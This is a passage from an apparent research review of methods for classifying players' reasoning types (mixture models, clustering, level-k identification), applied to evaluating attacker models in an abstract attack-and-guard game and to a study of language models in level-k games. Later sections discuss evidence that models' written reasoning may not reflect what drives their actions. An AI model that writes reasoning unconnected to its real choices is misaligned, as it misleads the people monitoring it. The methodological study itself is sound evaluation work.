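Theory can also supply rules that react to events. In strategy frequency estimation, a type is a complete plan for a repeated game, such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In describing *stratEst*, a software package for this method, Dvorak traces the method to mixture models by Stahl and Wilson in the 1990s and calls a 2011 paper by Dal Bó and Fréchette influential. Dal Bó and Fréchette had people repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player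 gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because finite data can't cover the infinitely many possible plans, they listed six candidates, allowed for mistakes, and estimated each plan's share by maximum likelihood. Among experienced players, always defecting and tit for tat accounted for about 80% of the data.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used the method to compare how people play against each other and against a chatbot. When players could chat before every round, the estimated share of tit for tat was 40% against another person and zero against the chatbot. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the chatbot. But cooperation rarely broke down, so these estimates don't cleanly separate tit for tat from unconditional cooperation.

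This version of the method suits attackers that can test drafts. The candidate rules might include "always use B" and "repeat a family that worked, otherwise switch". To fit them, the analyst needs the order of the attempts and their results, not just counts such as 6, 21 and 3, because the second rule's prediction depends on whether the previous attempt worked.

The results of a mixture model depend on which candidate types it includes. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical abilities and behavior in strategic-form games*, included 15 types and found that six mattered among 154 subjects. Level 1 was the largest, with 60%. An altruistic type, which maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs, made up 7%. Most earlier studies had found little evidence of such a type, but Bayer and Renou had extended the usual list with types that care about the other player's payoff.

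### Types from data

Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, tried to avoid listing the types in advance. Their 139 subjects chose between two options in each of 15 rounds. One option paid less on average at first but earned a large bonus once a subject had chosen it six times, so a good player had to give up some money early on. The best strategy was too complicated to work out by hand.

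Houser and colleagues modeled subjects' choices without describing any strategies. They assumed that a subject values an option at its immediate payoff plus a function of the choices made so far, plus random error. The function was a polynomial whose coefficients differed by type, and it could approximate optimal play, complete shortsightedness and much in between. They fitted versions with one to four types by Gibbs sampling, and the three-type version clearly had the highest marginal likelihood. More than a third of subjects were "near rational" and lost only about 2% of the earnings available from optimal play. About 40% were "fatalists", who played as if they underestimated their influence on later payoffs, and lost 12%. The remaining quarter were "confused" and lost 19%. For 86% of subjects, one type had a posterior probability of at least 0.9.

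A similar model of an attacker might make the value of a family depend on which drafts have failed and how many test queries remain. The analyst would still have to choose the function's inputs and the distribution of the errors. Houser and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that they can never rule out that subjects used information the model omits. They also checked their procedure on simulated subjects whose types they knew. An analyst could easily do the same for attackers by generating choices from known types and seeing whether the model recovers them.

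Another approach is to cluster the choices themselves. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2018), in *Identifying discrete behavioural types*, reanalyzed six experiments with 551 people in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund that benefited the whole group. They stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20, which gives 21 numbers per person. The standard typology, based partly on theory and partly on inspecting the data, distinguishes free riders, conditional cooperators (who give more when others do), "hump-shaped" contributors (who give most when others give a middling amount) and everyone else.

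Fallucchi and colleagues instead grouped the 21-number answers by distance, using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each person alone and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. With the number of groups fixed at four, the method split conditional cooperators into strong ones, who roughly match the others' contributions, and weak ones, who give about half as much. The hump-shaped type no longer formed its own group, and 25 of its 39 members had been closer on average to the members of another type than to those of their own.

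The clusters were tighter, as expected, because the algorithm was built to make them so. A better test was whether the groups predicted how much people contributed without knowing what the others had done, since that choice wasn't used to form the groups. The standard types predicted little beyond low contributions from free riders. The clusters predicted more. Strong conditional cooperators contributed an average of 10.0 tokens and weak ones 8.2, a statistically significant difference.

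This result suggests that types from theory don't always beat clusters. But Fallucchi et al. clustered people by their responses to 21 situations, whereas semantic clustering groups individual texts. The nearest equivalent for attackers would be to record how often each one uses A, B and C against a range of defenders, then cluster those profiles. Fallucchi et al. and Houser et al. both suggest combining the approaches by using clusters found in the data as candidate types for a mixture model that specifies each type exactly.

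### Mixtures compared with text clusters

A mixture model assigns a probability to every choice an attacker could make, which k-means and HDBSCAN do not. An analyst can therefore score two rival typologies on attacks that were not used to fit either one. The mixture model also allows for errors. When a level-2 attacker uses A by mistake, semantic clustering groups that attack with other A attacks, while the mixture model treats it as one of the errors expected from level 2. A mixture model fitted to text embeddings would also have a likelihood, but for positions in the encoder's space. It would improve the clustering but would not describe how attackers respond to defenders.

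Both methods tend to find groups where there are none. If attackers' rates of using B were spread evenly between 40% and 90%, their counts in 30 attempts would vary about twice as much as a single type with one error rate allows. An information criterion would favor adding a second type, and perhaps a third, and longer samples would push the posterior probabilities closer to 0 and 1, even though the boundary between the types would be arbitrary. To guard against this, the analyst can also fit a model with a continuous range of preferences and check which model predicts new attackers better.

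A missing type is harder to notice, because the posterior probabilities cover only the types on the list and always add up to one. Suppose an attacker has learned the equilibrium mix of the A-B-C game and in 30 attempts uses A 8 times, B 9 times and C 13 times. With levels 0, 1 and 2 on the list, the posterior for level 0 is 0.99995, so the model classifies this attacker, with near certainty, as one that picks at random. If the analyst adds an equilibrium type with the same prior as the others, the posterior for that type is 0.66 and the posterior for level 0 drops to 0.34.

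The usual remedy, checking whether the winning type fits well in absolute terms, wouldn't help here. Level 0 already has a log-likelihood of −33.0, and no fixed mix of A, B and C could raise it above −32.3. It would take around 300 attempts in the same proportions to show clearly that the attacker wasn't choosing uniformly.

Human studies suggest that missing types are common. In the model of Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, any guess above 43.3 can only be level 0, so a person who expected an average of 80 and sensibly answered 53 would count as random. Hahn and colleagues did not assign levels, and instead had people play the guessing game with six targets, from 0.3 times the average to the average itself. A step-by-step reasoner's answers must rise with the target fraction along a curve that passes through zero and never becomes less steep, whatever their starting point and beliefs. Only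 about 25% of players gave such answers. This is an upper bound on the share who reason in steps, because other rules could produce the same answers.

The most direct comparison comes from the guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, whose original analysis left 33 of 88 players unclassified, as Hahn and colleagues note. Bland's mixture, fitted to choices from the same experiment, included only levels 1 to 5, so the shares of those levels add up to 100% and leave none for players of other types. Researchers still find new types in games that economists have studied for decades. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) clustered the contributions of 2,938 people in repeated public-goods games by how they changed over time, and report a group of 21.4% that earlier models had missed.

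## When behavior cannot reveal the type

When two candidate types predict the same choices in a game, more data from that game can't separate them. The analyst's choice between them then depends only on the prior. This problem is harder to fix than a missing type, which the analyst can add to the list of candidates.

### Different levels, same attack

In the A-B-C game, attackers at levels 2 and 3 both use B, and attackers at levels 1 and 4 both use A. If the analyst's prior makes level 2 three times as likely as level 3 for the attacker that used B in 21 of its 30 attempts, the posterior ratio is also three to one, because both levels give the data the same probability. More attempts would not change that ratio. Estimating the shares of the two levels from many attackers doesn't help either, since every split between them fits equally well.

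The attacker's errors can sometimes distinguish levels that share the same best attack. A level-1 attacker expects random guarding, so its second-best attack is B, while a level-4 attacker expects a guard on B, so its second-best is C. With logit errors and λ = 10, a level-1 attacker uses A, B and C 56%, 29% and 15% of the time, and a level-4 attacker uses them 88%, 1% and 12% of the time. This works only if the errors follow the logit rule. If they are spread evenly, the two levels look identical. Levels 2 and 3 can't be told apart under either rule, because both are certain of a guard on A and so make the same errors.

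Zhang and Sarkar turn this into a formal requirement in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. Let a(k) be the action of a level-k player. A game is *level-K distinguishable* if

a(i) ≠ a(j) for all levels 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K

In a game with finitely many actions, the sequence a(0), a(1), a(2), … eventually repeats itself. If it contains only n different actions, an observer can distinguish at most n levels from play in that game, including level 0.

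In some games, a level-2 player behaves just like a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar discuss a negotiation game, adapted from an earlier test of language models, in which two players each claim items from a shared pool and get them only if the claims are compatible. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and a hat. A level-1 player's best response is to claim everything left over, which is one book and one hat. A level-2 player expects that claim and takes the rest, which is two books and a hat again. The level-0 and level-2 claims match whatever the level-0 player chooses.

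Zhang and Sarkar built a game that avoids this, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for a whole number from 1 to 20. Players receive the number they ask for, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbor's number and 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbor's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects 20 on both sides, so it asks for 17 and expects to receive 27. Levels 2 and 3 ask for 14 and 11 by the same reasoning. A level-4 player expects 11 on both sides. Asking for 8 would pay 18 and asking for 20 would pay 20, but asking for 18 pays 21, so the sequence jumps back up:

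20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then 20 again

Levels 0 to 9 all choose different numbers. The jumps between these numbers also make it possible to detect a shortcut. In a game where each level chooses a number 2 lower than the last, a model can work out one step and multiply it by the level. A model that tried this in the ring game would answer 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

### Four language models, ten levels

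Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on Ring 11–20 and adapted versions of three classic games. In the modified 11–20 game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for asking for 1 less. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. In the Nash demand game, two players demand shares of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

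The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct reply was always one level higher. In one condition the prompt described the opponent's level, and in the other the model had to infer it from 30 past actions it could look up. A quantal response rule generated those actions. The figures below are for its highest precision, λ = 10, with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Game | Level described, Sonnet 4.6 | Level described, other three | Level inferred, all four |
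|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When the prompt described the level, Sonnet was within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials in every game. Each best response it worked out was correct, but beyond level 4 it tended to stop one step early. The prompts also changed at that point, from describing the opponent's sophistication in words to naming its level, so depth may not be the cause.

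Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply and unevenly when models have to infer the level, but much of the drop may come from the scoring. The correct action is defined as the best response to the one action an error-free opponent would take. However, the 30 past actions contain errors, and a sensible player takes those into account.

In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent that follows the paper's sampling rule demands 19 about 41% of the time and nearly always demands less otherwise. The scoring treats 18 as the correct level-2 reply, but 18 earns something only if the opponent demands more than 18, and it averages about 5.9. A demand of 15 averages about 10.5, so a model that chose it would have replied better but would be classified as level 5 instead of level 2.

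The same calculation fits the other games. In the all-pay auction, the best bid against the noisy record is one above the "correct" bid for opponents at levels 1 to 8, and 78% to 90% of the models' answers were within one level of the target. In the modified 11–20 game, the bonus depends on an exact distance, so the best reply to the noisy record is usually the "correct" one, and accuracy stayed high. The main exception is at level 10, where the "correct" request is 50 but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The opponent makes its usual request of 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68.3 on average, less than the 70 guaranteed by asking for 70.

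An analyst could make the same mistake with an attacker that has learned a defender's real habits, including lapses. Such an attacker may prefer an attack that a strict level-k sequence assigns to the wrong level.

### A free anchor

The levels that behavior can distinguish also depend on the anchor, the assumed level-0 behavior. With uniform level-0 players, an attacker that uses A is at level 1 or 4, and one that uses B is at level 2 or 3. Suppose the analyst instead assumes that the level-0 defender always guards A, because it is the best-known attack, and keeps the level-0 attacker uniform. The level-1 and level-2 attackers then use B. The level-2 defender responds by guarding B, so the level-3 attacker uses A, as does the level-4 attacker. With the same data, an attacker that uses B is now at level 1 or 2, and one that uses A is at level 3 or 4.

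Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, prove a general result of this kind. They keep only the assumptions that level-k models share, chiefly that players expect opponents of lower levels, and let the anchor vary. Even high-level players may then choose any *justifiable* action, meaning any action that is a best response to some belief about the opponent. In the A-B-C game this includes C, which no attacker above level 0 uses under the uniform anchor. For example, a level-5 attacker may choose C because it believes that it faces a level-0 defender whose mix of guards makes C the best attack.

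Experimenters can avoid choosing an anchor by looking at what changes a player's behavior. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, did this with ring games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's. Player 1 needs to predict player 2, who needs to predict player 3, who needs to predict player 4. Player 4 has an action that is best whatever the others do.

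Each subject plays every position in two such rings. The rings are identical except for player 4's payoffs, which make a different action dominant in each. That changes the best choice of player 3, which changes the best choice of player 2, and so on. Kneeland's identifying assumption is that people don't respond to payoffs further along the ring than they reason. The level then shows in which positions a subject's choice changes:

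| | As player 1 | As player 2 | As player 3 | As player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | same | same | same | changes |
| Level 2 | same | same | changes | changes |
| Level 3 | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Level 4 or above | changes | changes | changes | changes |

The table does not include what a level-0 player does. Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% were rational and believed that others were, 44% also held second-order beliefs in others' rationality, and 22% held at least third-order beliefs.

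The method still has to allow for some mistaken choices, but allowing too many produces false levels. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, repeated the classification with 179 students, each making eight choices. When every choice had to fit, 63% of the students matched no type. Allowing one exception reduced that share to 15% and gave a distribution of levels close to Kneeland's. Jin also simulated 10,000 players who chose at random. About 6% of them received a level of 1 or higher when one exception was allowed, and 25% when two were. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can also distort the level an experimenter finds, and propose a new class, "e-ring" games, to address this.

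### Belief or ability

A reliable level can still have two meanings. A level-2 player may be unable to reason further, or may be able to but think that the opponent is at level 1. Liu and Ziegler point out that level-k models leave open whether a fitted level reflects a limit on the player's own reasoning or the player's beliefs about others.

An attacker that uses A because it underestimates the defender could quickly become more dangerous if it learned more about the defender. The same information would change little for an attacker that uses A because it cannot follow the reasoning any further.

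Jin changed the order of moves to separate a player's own limited reasoning from her doubts about other players' reasoning. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's depends on Charlie's, and Charlie has a dominant action. When all three move at once, Ann may ignore Charlie's payoffs because she can't trace the connection, or because she doubts that Bob will work out what Charlie will do. Jin then let Bob see Charlie's choice before moving. Bob no longer has to predict anything, so Ann has little reason to doubt him. If she still ignores Charlie's payoffs, it is probably because she can't trace the connection.

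In the full experiment, with four players to a ring, 50 students behaved as level 2 when everyone moved at once. Jin classified 21 of them as having reached the limit of their ability, 21 as held back by their beliefs, and 8 as neither. Of the 39 students at level 3, 20 were classified as at their limit, 15 as held back by their beliefs, and 4 as neither. The level-2 students classified as held back by their beliefs did much better on a short reasoning test than those at their limit, although the two groups had behaved alike in the simultaneous games. The corresponding level-3 groups showed no such difference. If the sequential version is easier to think through, Jin's count of students at their limit is too low.

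Other designs have the same goal. *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2017) separates cognitive limits from beliefs with a "tutorial method" that relies only on people's choices. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) proposes a test that needs no separate measure of ability or sophistication.

### The right choice for another reason

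Training can lead an attacker to B without any belief about the defender, or the attacker might have copied B from a published collection of attacks. Kline (2018) explains in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* that no experiment can exclude every alternative, because infinitely many rules reproduce any set of observed choices and differ only in games the subject hasn't played. Data can therefore separate types only within a restricted list.

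Recall of published answers is a particular problem with language models. Zhang and Sarkar cite studies in which models did worse when random payoff tables replaced well-known games, and in which models kept playing the textbook strategy after the payoffs had changed. Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the numbers in the 11–20 game so that the published answer was no longer the best one.

Experimenters can ask human players what they expect. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, combined choices and stated beliefs for 394 students who played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Before each game, a student chose one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or tit for tat. In the first and last games, students also estimated what percentage of others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. In the first game, they didn't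 know they would be asked for estimates until after they had chosen, so the question couldn't influence their choice.

One student chose to always defect and expected everyone else to do the same. In that version of the game, always defecting is also the best response to opponents who pick among the ten strategies at random, so the choice fits both level 1 and level 2. The student's stated belief points to level 2, because a level-1 player would have expected all ten strategies equally often. A second student made the same choice but expected half of the others to always defect and half to play a harsher form of tit for tat. That belief fits neither level, so Gill and Rosokha did not assign this student to either.

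Beliefs don't resolve every case. Gill and Rosokha count a student as level 1 or 2 if both the choice and the belief are close enough to what that level predicts, with closeness measured in lost payoff. Almost no students qualify if the tolerance is very small, and many fit both levels if it is large. Gill and Rosokha therefore chose the tolerance at which the most students fit exactly one level, a payoff loss of about 11% to 12%.

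| | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Last game | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Even with two kinds of evidence and the most favorable tolerance, only 35% of students in the first game and 40% in the last could be assigned a unique level.

### Defenders as instruments

Kline shows that types can be identified only if every pair of types predicts different behavior in at least one of the games the subjects play. An evaluator who studies attackers has an advantage over most economists because the defender is software, which the evaluator can rebuild to meet this condition.

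Suppose the A-B-C table describes the first defender. Against a second defender, A succeeds 50% of the time when the defender guards something else and never when it guards A, while B and C work as before. The attacker's prompt includes the success rates but not which of the three the defender guards. With uniform anchors, a level-1 attacker now uses B, which succeeds 36.7% of the time against random guarding, compared with 33.3% for A. The level-1 defender still guards A, so the level-2 attacker also uses B. But the level-2 defender expects B and guards it, so the level-3 attacker uses A. The level-4 attacker also expects the defender to guard B and uses A.

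Each of the first four levels produces a different pattern against these two defenders, but an attacker that ignores the prompt and always uses B would look the same as level 2. A third defender distinguishes this attacker from level 2. Its success rates are those in the first table, rotated so that B takes A's, C takes B's, and A takes C's.

| | First defender | Second defender | Third defender |
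|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A | B | B |
| Level 2 | B | B | C |
| Level 3 | B | A | C |
| Level 4 | A | A | B |
| Always A | A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B | B |

Level 5 repeats the pattern of level 1, so these three defenders can't identify higher levels. The evaluator would also have to check that the stated success rates hold for the attacker being evaluated, and should use only first drafts.

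A version of Kneeland's ring could remove the need for an anchor. The attacker's success depends on which family the defender guards, and the defender earns its reward by guarding the family that an auditor inspects. The auditor always has one best family to inspect, and the evaluator changes only which family that is, from A to B. An attacker that considers only its own payoffs, or only its own and the defender's, has no reason to change its attack. One that also considers the auditor's payoffs expects the defender to switch from guarding A to guarding B, so it switches its attack from B to A. If an attacker doesn't switch, the evaluator can use Jin's method and let the defender see the auditor's choice before choosing what to guard. An attacker that switches only in this version could already reason through the auditor's payoffs but didn't expect the defender to do so.

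Being able to copy an attacker also helps with another problem Kline describes. In a single game, people who each follow one rule half the time and another rule the other half produce the same overall data as a population split evenly between the two rules. Kline proves that if people can switch rules and there are at most R kinds of people, 2R − 1 suitable games are enough to identify the kinds and their shares. Learning and fatigue limit how often an experimenter can repeat a game with people, but an evaluator can run the same checkpoint thousands of times from a fresh start and see from its record whether it varies its attacks. The evaluator would still need several defenders to find out whether that variation comes from switching between rules or from errors in following one.

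### Stated reasoning in place of elicited beliefs

An evaluator could also ask an attacker what it expects the defender to do, or read the reasoning it writes before attacking. Even with people, asking has had mixed results. Jin reviews studies in which paying people to state their beliefs changed their choices, and others in which it didn't. In one study, only 66% of choices matched the stated belief. In another, most choices were one reasoning step below the stated belief. With an attacker, the evaluator can at least test whether asking changes its behavior by asking one copy and not another.

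Some evidence favors taking written reasoning seriously. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Zhang and Sarkar found that a model's stated belief and submitted action implied the same depth at almost every level. Sonnet's reasoning and actions both stopped one step early, which would be unlikely if the two were unrelated. When the models had to infer the level, all four were more accurate in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them (21% to 40%, against 10% to 19% in other trials). That comparison can't show that the written reasoning caused the improvement, and it uses the same questionable scoring.

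Zhang and Sarkar treat the agreement as an upper estimate because they could compare the two depths only when both were clear, which left out many confused trials. They tested whether the depths were consistent, not whether the reasoning produced the action. They cite earlier findings that models act on features of a prompt that they leave out of their explanations, and explain answers they had already chosen.

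A reward for committed reasoning, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues use, could discourage an attacker from writing down doubts about what the defender will do. Training an attacker only on success also gives it no incentive to describe its expectations accurately.

Asking for a single prediction can also leave a model's type unclear. In the modified 11–20 game, models facing a level-9 opponent identified its usual request almost exactly and then asked for 70. The belief and the action seem to contradict each other when converted into levels. They are compatible if the models allowed for the opponent's errors, but a single predicted number can't show whether they did. Asking for the probability of each choice the opponent could make, as Gill and Rosokha did for each strategy, would show this.

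The evaluator can then test whether a stated belief affects the attacker's choice. Suppose an attacker writes that it expects a guard on A, then uses B. The evaluator edits the sentence so that it predicts a guard on B, leaves everything else unchanged and lets the attacker continue from there. If the belief guides the choice, the attacker should switch to A. If it still uses B, its written belief is poor evidence of its type.

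## How stable type labels are in human players

A player's type label may not be stable even when the data can identify it. Economists have tested the stability of people's labels by measuring the same person again in nearly the same game, measuring that person in a different game, and predicting choices that weren't used to assign the label. Level-k models have often predicted group behavior well, but a person's label is usually a poor guide to what that person will do in a different kind of game.

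### The same person in ten games

Georganas and colleagues had 116 students play ten two-player games without feedback. Four were "undercutting games", so alike that playing all four comes close to repeating one measurement. In one of them, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If the opponent's number is 4 or lower, a player wins $10 by picking exactly one less. If it is higher, the player wins by picking 4. A level-1 player expects a random number and picks 4, a level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2. All higher levels pick 1, which is also the Nash equilibrium.

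The other six were guessing games from the experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which each player has their own range and target. In one game, the first player guesses between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the second player's guess. The second guesses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's guess. A first player at level 1 expects a guess of 600, the middle of the opponent's range, and guesses 420. A first player at level 2 expects the opponent to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of the first player's range (300), and guesses 273.

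Georganas and colleagues assigned each student a level in every game (0, 1, 2, 3 or equilibrium) and checked how often it stayed the same from one game to another. For comparison, they calculated how often two levels would match if they were drawn at random in the observed proportions. They also took pairs of students whose levels differed in both games and checked whether the same student had the higher level each time, which would happen half the time by chance.

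| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Same student ahead in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 77% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 53% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 48% |

In the undercutting games, 39% of students had the same level all four times. In the guessing games, 6% had the same level all six times. A student's level in one guessing game was almost useless for predicting their level in the next. Students' levels matched across the two families of games slightly less often than expected by chance.

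Even the little stability in the guessing games may be partly an artifact. Of the 43 students who kept one level in at least four of the six games, 37 were at level 1. Level-1 players expect opponents to guess randomly, so a poor answer lowers their expected payoff only slightly, and the logit rule therefore predicts a wide spread of answers. As a result, many answers fit level 1 better than any other level. Georganas and colleagues point out that level 1 would usually be the most common type even if guesses were generated randomly.

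Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb for playing games, and that the form of the game determines which one they use. The instructions may matter too. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave their subjects much longer instructions and admitted only those who could calculate best responses. In their data, a player's level matched between two guessing games 41.9% of the time, against 32.3% by chance. Some of the remaining instability came from measuring a level with a single choice. When Georganas and colleagues estimated levels from eight of these guessing games at a time, the ranking of players became almost as stable as in the undercutting games. Pooling games did not help with their own students, whose instructions were short.

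Earlier evidence of stable types came from easier tests. Georganas and colleagues describe a study in which Stahl and Wilson estimated people's types from nine games and checked them on three others. Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of 48 people as stable, but a person needed only a 15% probability of having the original type, based on the three new games. Georganas and colleagues also review a study that tested its labels by repeatedly drawing random samples from each person's choices. Only 8 of 17 people kept their label in at least 95% of the samples.

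### Ability, experience and the opponent

If a level measured a lasting ability to reason about others, tests of ability should predict it. Before the games, the students took five short tests, which covered general intelligence, working memory, reading emotions from photographs of eyes, resisting tempting wrong answers, and avoiding a bad bid for a company. Most of the scores did not predict levels. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse at reading emotions, but the guessing games showed no such link. In the guessing games, level-2 students did better than those at level 3 or equilibrium on the questions with tempting wrong answers. The level-2 students may simply have been good at finding profitable choices, because most of their opponents appeared to be level 1 and the level-2 choice therefore earned the most.

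The students also made separate choices against a random opponent, the person with the highest total test score and the person with the lowest. In the undercutting games, they tended to play at higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer. In the guessing games, the opponent made no clear difference. Neither the test scores nor a student's usual level predicted who would adjust. So a level measured against one opponent may not apply to another, even in the same game.

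Other experiments do find a link with ability. In Gill and Rosokha's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, both cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels. Because levels can rise with experience, a player's label can become outdated even when the game stays the same.

### Depth of reasoning as a random choice

Imperfect measurement makes people look less consistent than they are. *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues) gives an example in which everyone has a fixed level and an analyst identifies it correctly 90% of the time in each of five kinds of game. The chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of these people would seem to change level even though none do.

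They therefore designed games in which a change of level shows up directly in the choices. In one, two sellers each choose a price from 110 to 200. The seller with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns either 20% or 80% of it. Each seller has their own percentage, and both percentages are public.

A level-1 seller expects the rival to set a random price. If its own percentage is 20%, it charges 110 to avoid being the more expensive seller. If its own percentage is 80%, it charges 170, because being more expensive loses it little money. The rival's percentage doesn't affect this choice. A level-2 seller expects the rival to reason this way and undercuts the price it expects. It charges 110 if the rival's percentage is 20% and 160 if it is 80%, whatever its own percentage. In this game and two others, level-1 players respond only to their own payoffs and level-2 players only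 to the rival's.

Cooper and colleagues had 224 students play four versions of each of these games, plus four versions of two more. In an average game, about 20% of students changed their choices as level 1 predicts but not as level 2 predicts, and about 2% did the reverse. Only one student behaved like level 1 in all three games, and none behaved like level 2 in all three.

This test is strict, since a single slip can disqualify a consistent player, so Cooper and colleagues also fitted a mixture model that allows for noisy choices. The model has three types that stay at one level (0, 1 or 2) and two that change level at random, either for every choice or only when the kind of game changes. They estimated that 43% of students change level for every choice and 46% only when the kind of game changes. About 10% stay at level 1, and almost nobody stays at level 0 or 2.

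People who change level acted as level 0 in an estimated 29% of cases, level 1 in 56% and level 2 in 15%. Someone who drew a level independently for each game from these proportions would still show the same level in two games 42% of the time (0.29² + 0.56² + 0.15²). Tests of stability therefore need to compare how often labels repeat with this chance rate.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the changes of level. Students always played two of the games last. When the payoff parameter was low, these games had clearly bad options, which students avoided in 92% and 98% of choices. Students also used higher levels more often when deeper reasoning paid more. Those who scored better on a test of visual patterns were more likely to reason at level 1 than level 0, but they were not reliably more consistent. Cooper and colleagues conclude that depth of reasoning is itself a choice and, like other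 choices, partly random.

When Cooper and colleagues allowed only fixed levels, their model had to treat changes of level as errors, so the estimated precision fell from 0.175 to 0.076. Under such a model, an attacker that switches between two strategies and executes both well could look like one that executes a single strategy carelessly.

### An anchor that does not travel

A good level-0 anchor for one game may be wrong for another. The clearest evidence comes from hide-and-seek, the closest of these games in form to attack and defense. A hider puts a treasure in one of four boxes labeled A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one. The hider, like an attacker, wants to avoid the other player's choice, and the seeker wants to match it. In equilibrium, both players choose each box 25% of the time.

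Wolff's *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* compares choices in this game with choices in a discoordination game, where each player wants to pick a different box from the other, and with the boxes people click when there is no game.

| | First A | B | Middle A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 15% | 29% | 30% | 25% |
| Seekers | 9% | 22% | 51% | 18% |
| Players in the discoordination game | 15% | 26% | 40% | 18% |
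| People asked to click any box | 21% | 38% | 35% | 6% |

Seekers strongly favor the middle A, which is also the hiders' most common choice. In 2007 Crawford and Iriberri proposed a level-k model to explain this. They assumed that level-0 players are drawn to boxes that stand out, and that the middle A stands out least. A level-1 hider chooses the middle A because a level-0 seeker is least likely to look there, and a level-2 seeker looks there because it expects a level-1 hider. The model fitted the data very well, but Crawford and Iriberri had inferred what stands out from the same choices they wanted to explain.

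Wolff measured how much each box stood out separately, in six experiments. Some participants clicked on any box they liked, others guessed which boxes those people had clicked, and others rated how conspicuous each box was. B stood out most in all six experiments, and the middle A was never the single least conspicuous box. With these measurements as the anchor, the standard level-k model improved on the equilibrium's fit by at most about a third as much as it had with Crawford and Iriberri's anchor. The best version also required an odd population, with 38% of players at level 0, 48% at level 3 and none at level 2.

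Wolff then changed the model so that players who are indifferent between several boxes favor the conspicuous ones. This restored most of the fit for hide-and-seek, but in the discoordination game the revised model predicted that B would be the most common choice, at 44%, when players most often chose the middle A. Even with a personal anchor for each participant, based on their own guesses about what others would click, the best estimate put 91% of players at level 0 and still predicted that B would be the most common choice.

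This result bears on an earlier dispute that Wolff describes. In 2014, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden showed that no single anchor could explain hide-and-seek, discoordination and coordination games played with the same labels. (In a coordination game, both players want to choose the same option.) Crawford replied that level-k models shouldn't apply to coordination games, where people seem to ask what would be best for the pair as a team. Wolff accepts that the 2014 study can't settle the question without the coordination games, but finds that the model fails even when only hide-and-seek and discoordination games are considered. Still, no rival model explains the recurring pattern in hide-and-seek, and Wolff suggests that perhaps only some people reason in levels.

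Players can also be wrong about what level-0 players do, although in one study of Nagel's guessing game their beliefs were roughly right. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 students in teams of two. Each student suggested a choice and wrote a message to persuade their partner, and research assistants inferred each student's reasoning from the messages. Students who described a starting point put it at an average of 57.6, while those who showed no strategic reasoning suggested an average of 49.8. The difference was not statistically significant.

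They were wrong in a second game. Ten boxes in a row contain the amounts 11 to 20. Each team receives the amount in the box it chooses, plus a bonus of 20 if its box is immediately to the left of the other team's. The usual anchor is 20, the largest amount, so when the boxes run from 11 up to 20, the level-1 choice is 19. Wang and colleagues studied a version in which the boxes run from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the right-hand end. In that version, the level-1 choice is 11 and the level-9 choice is 19.

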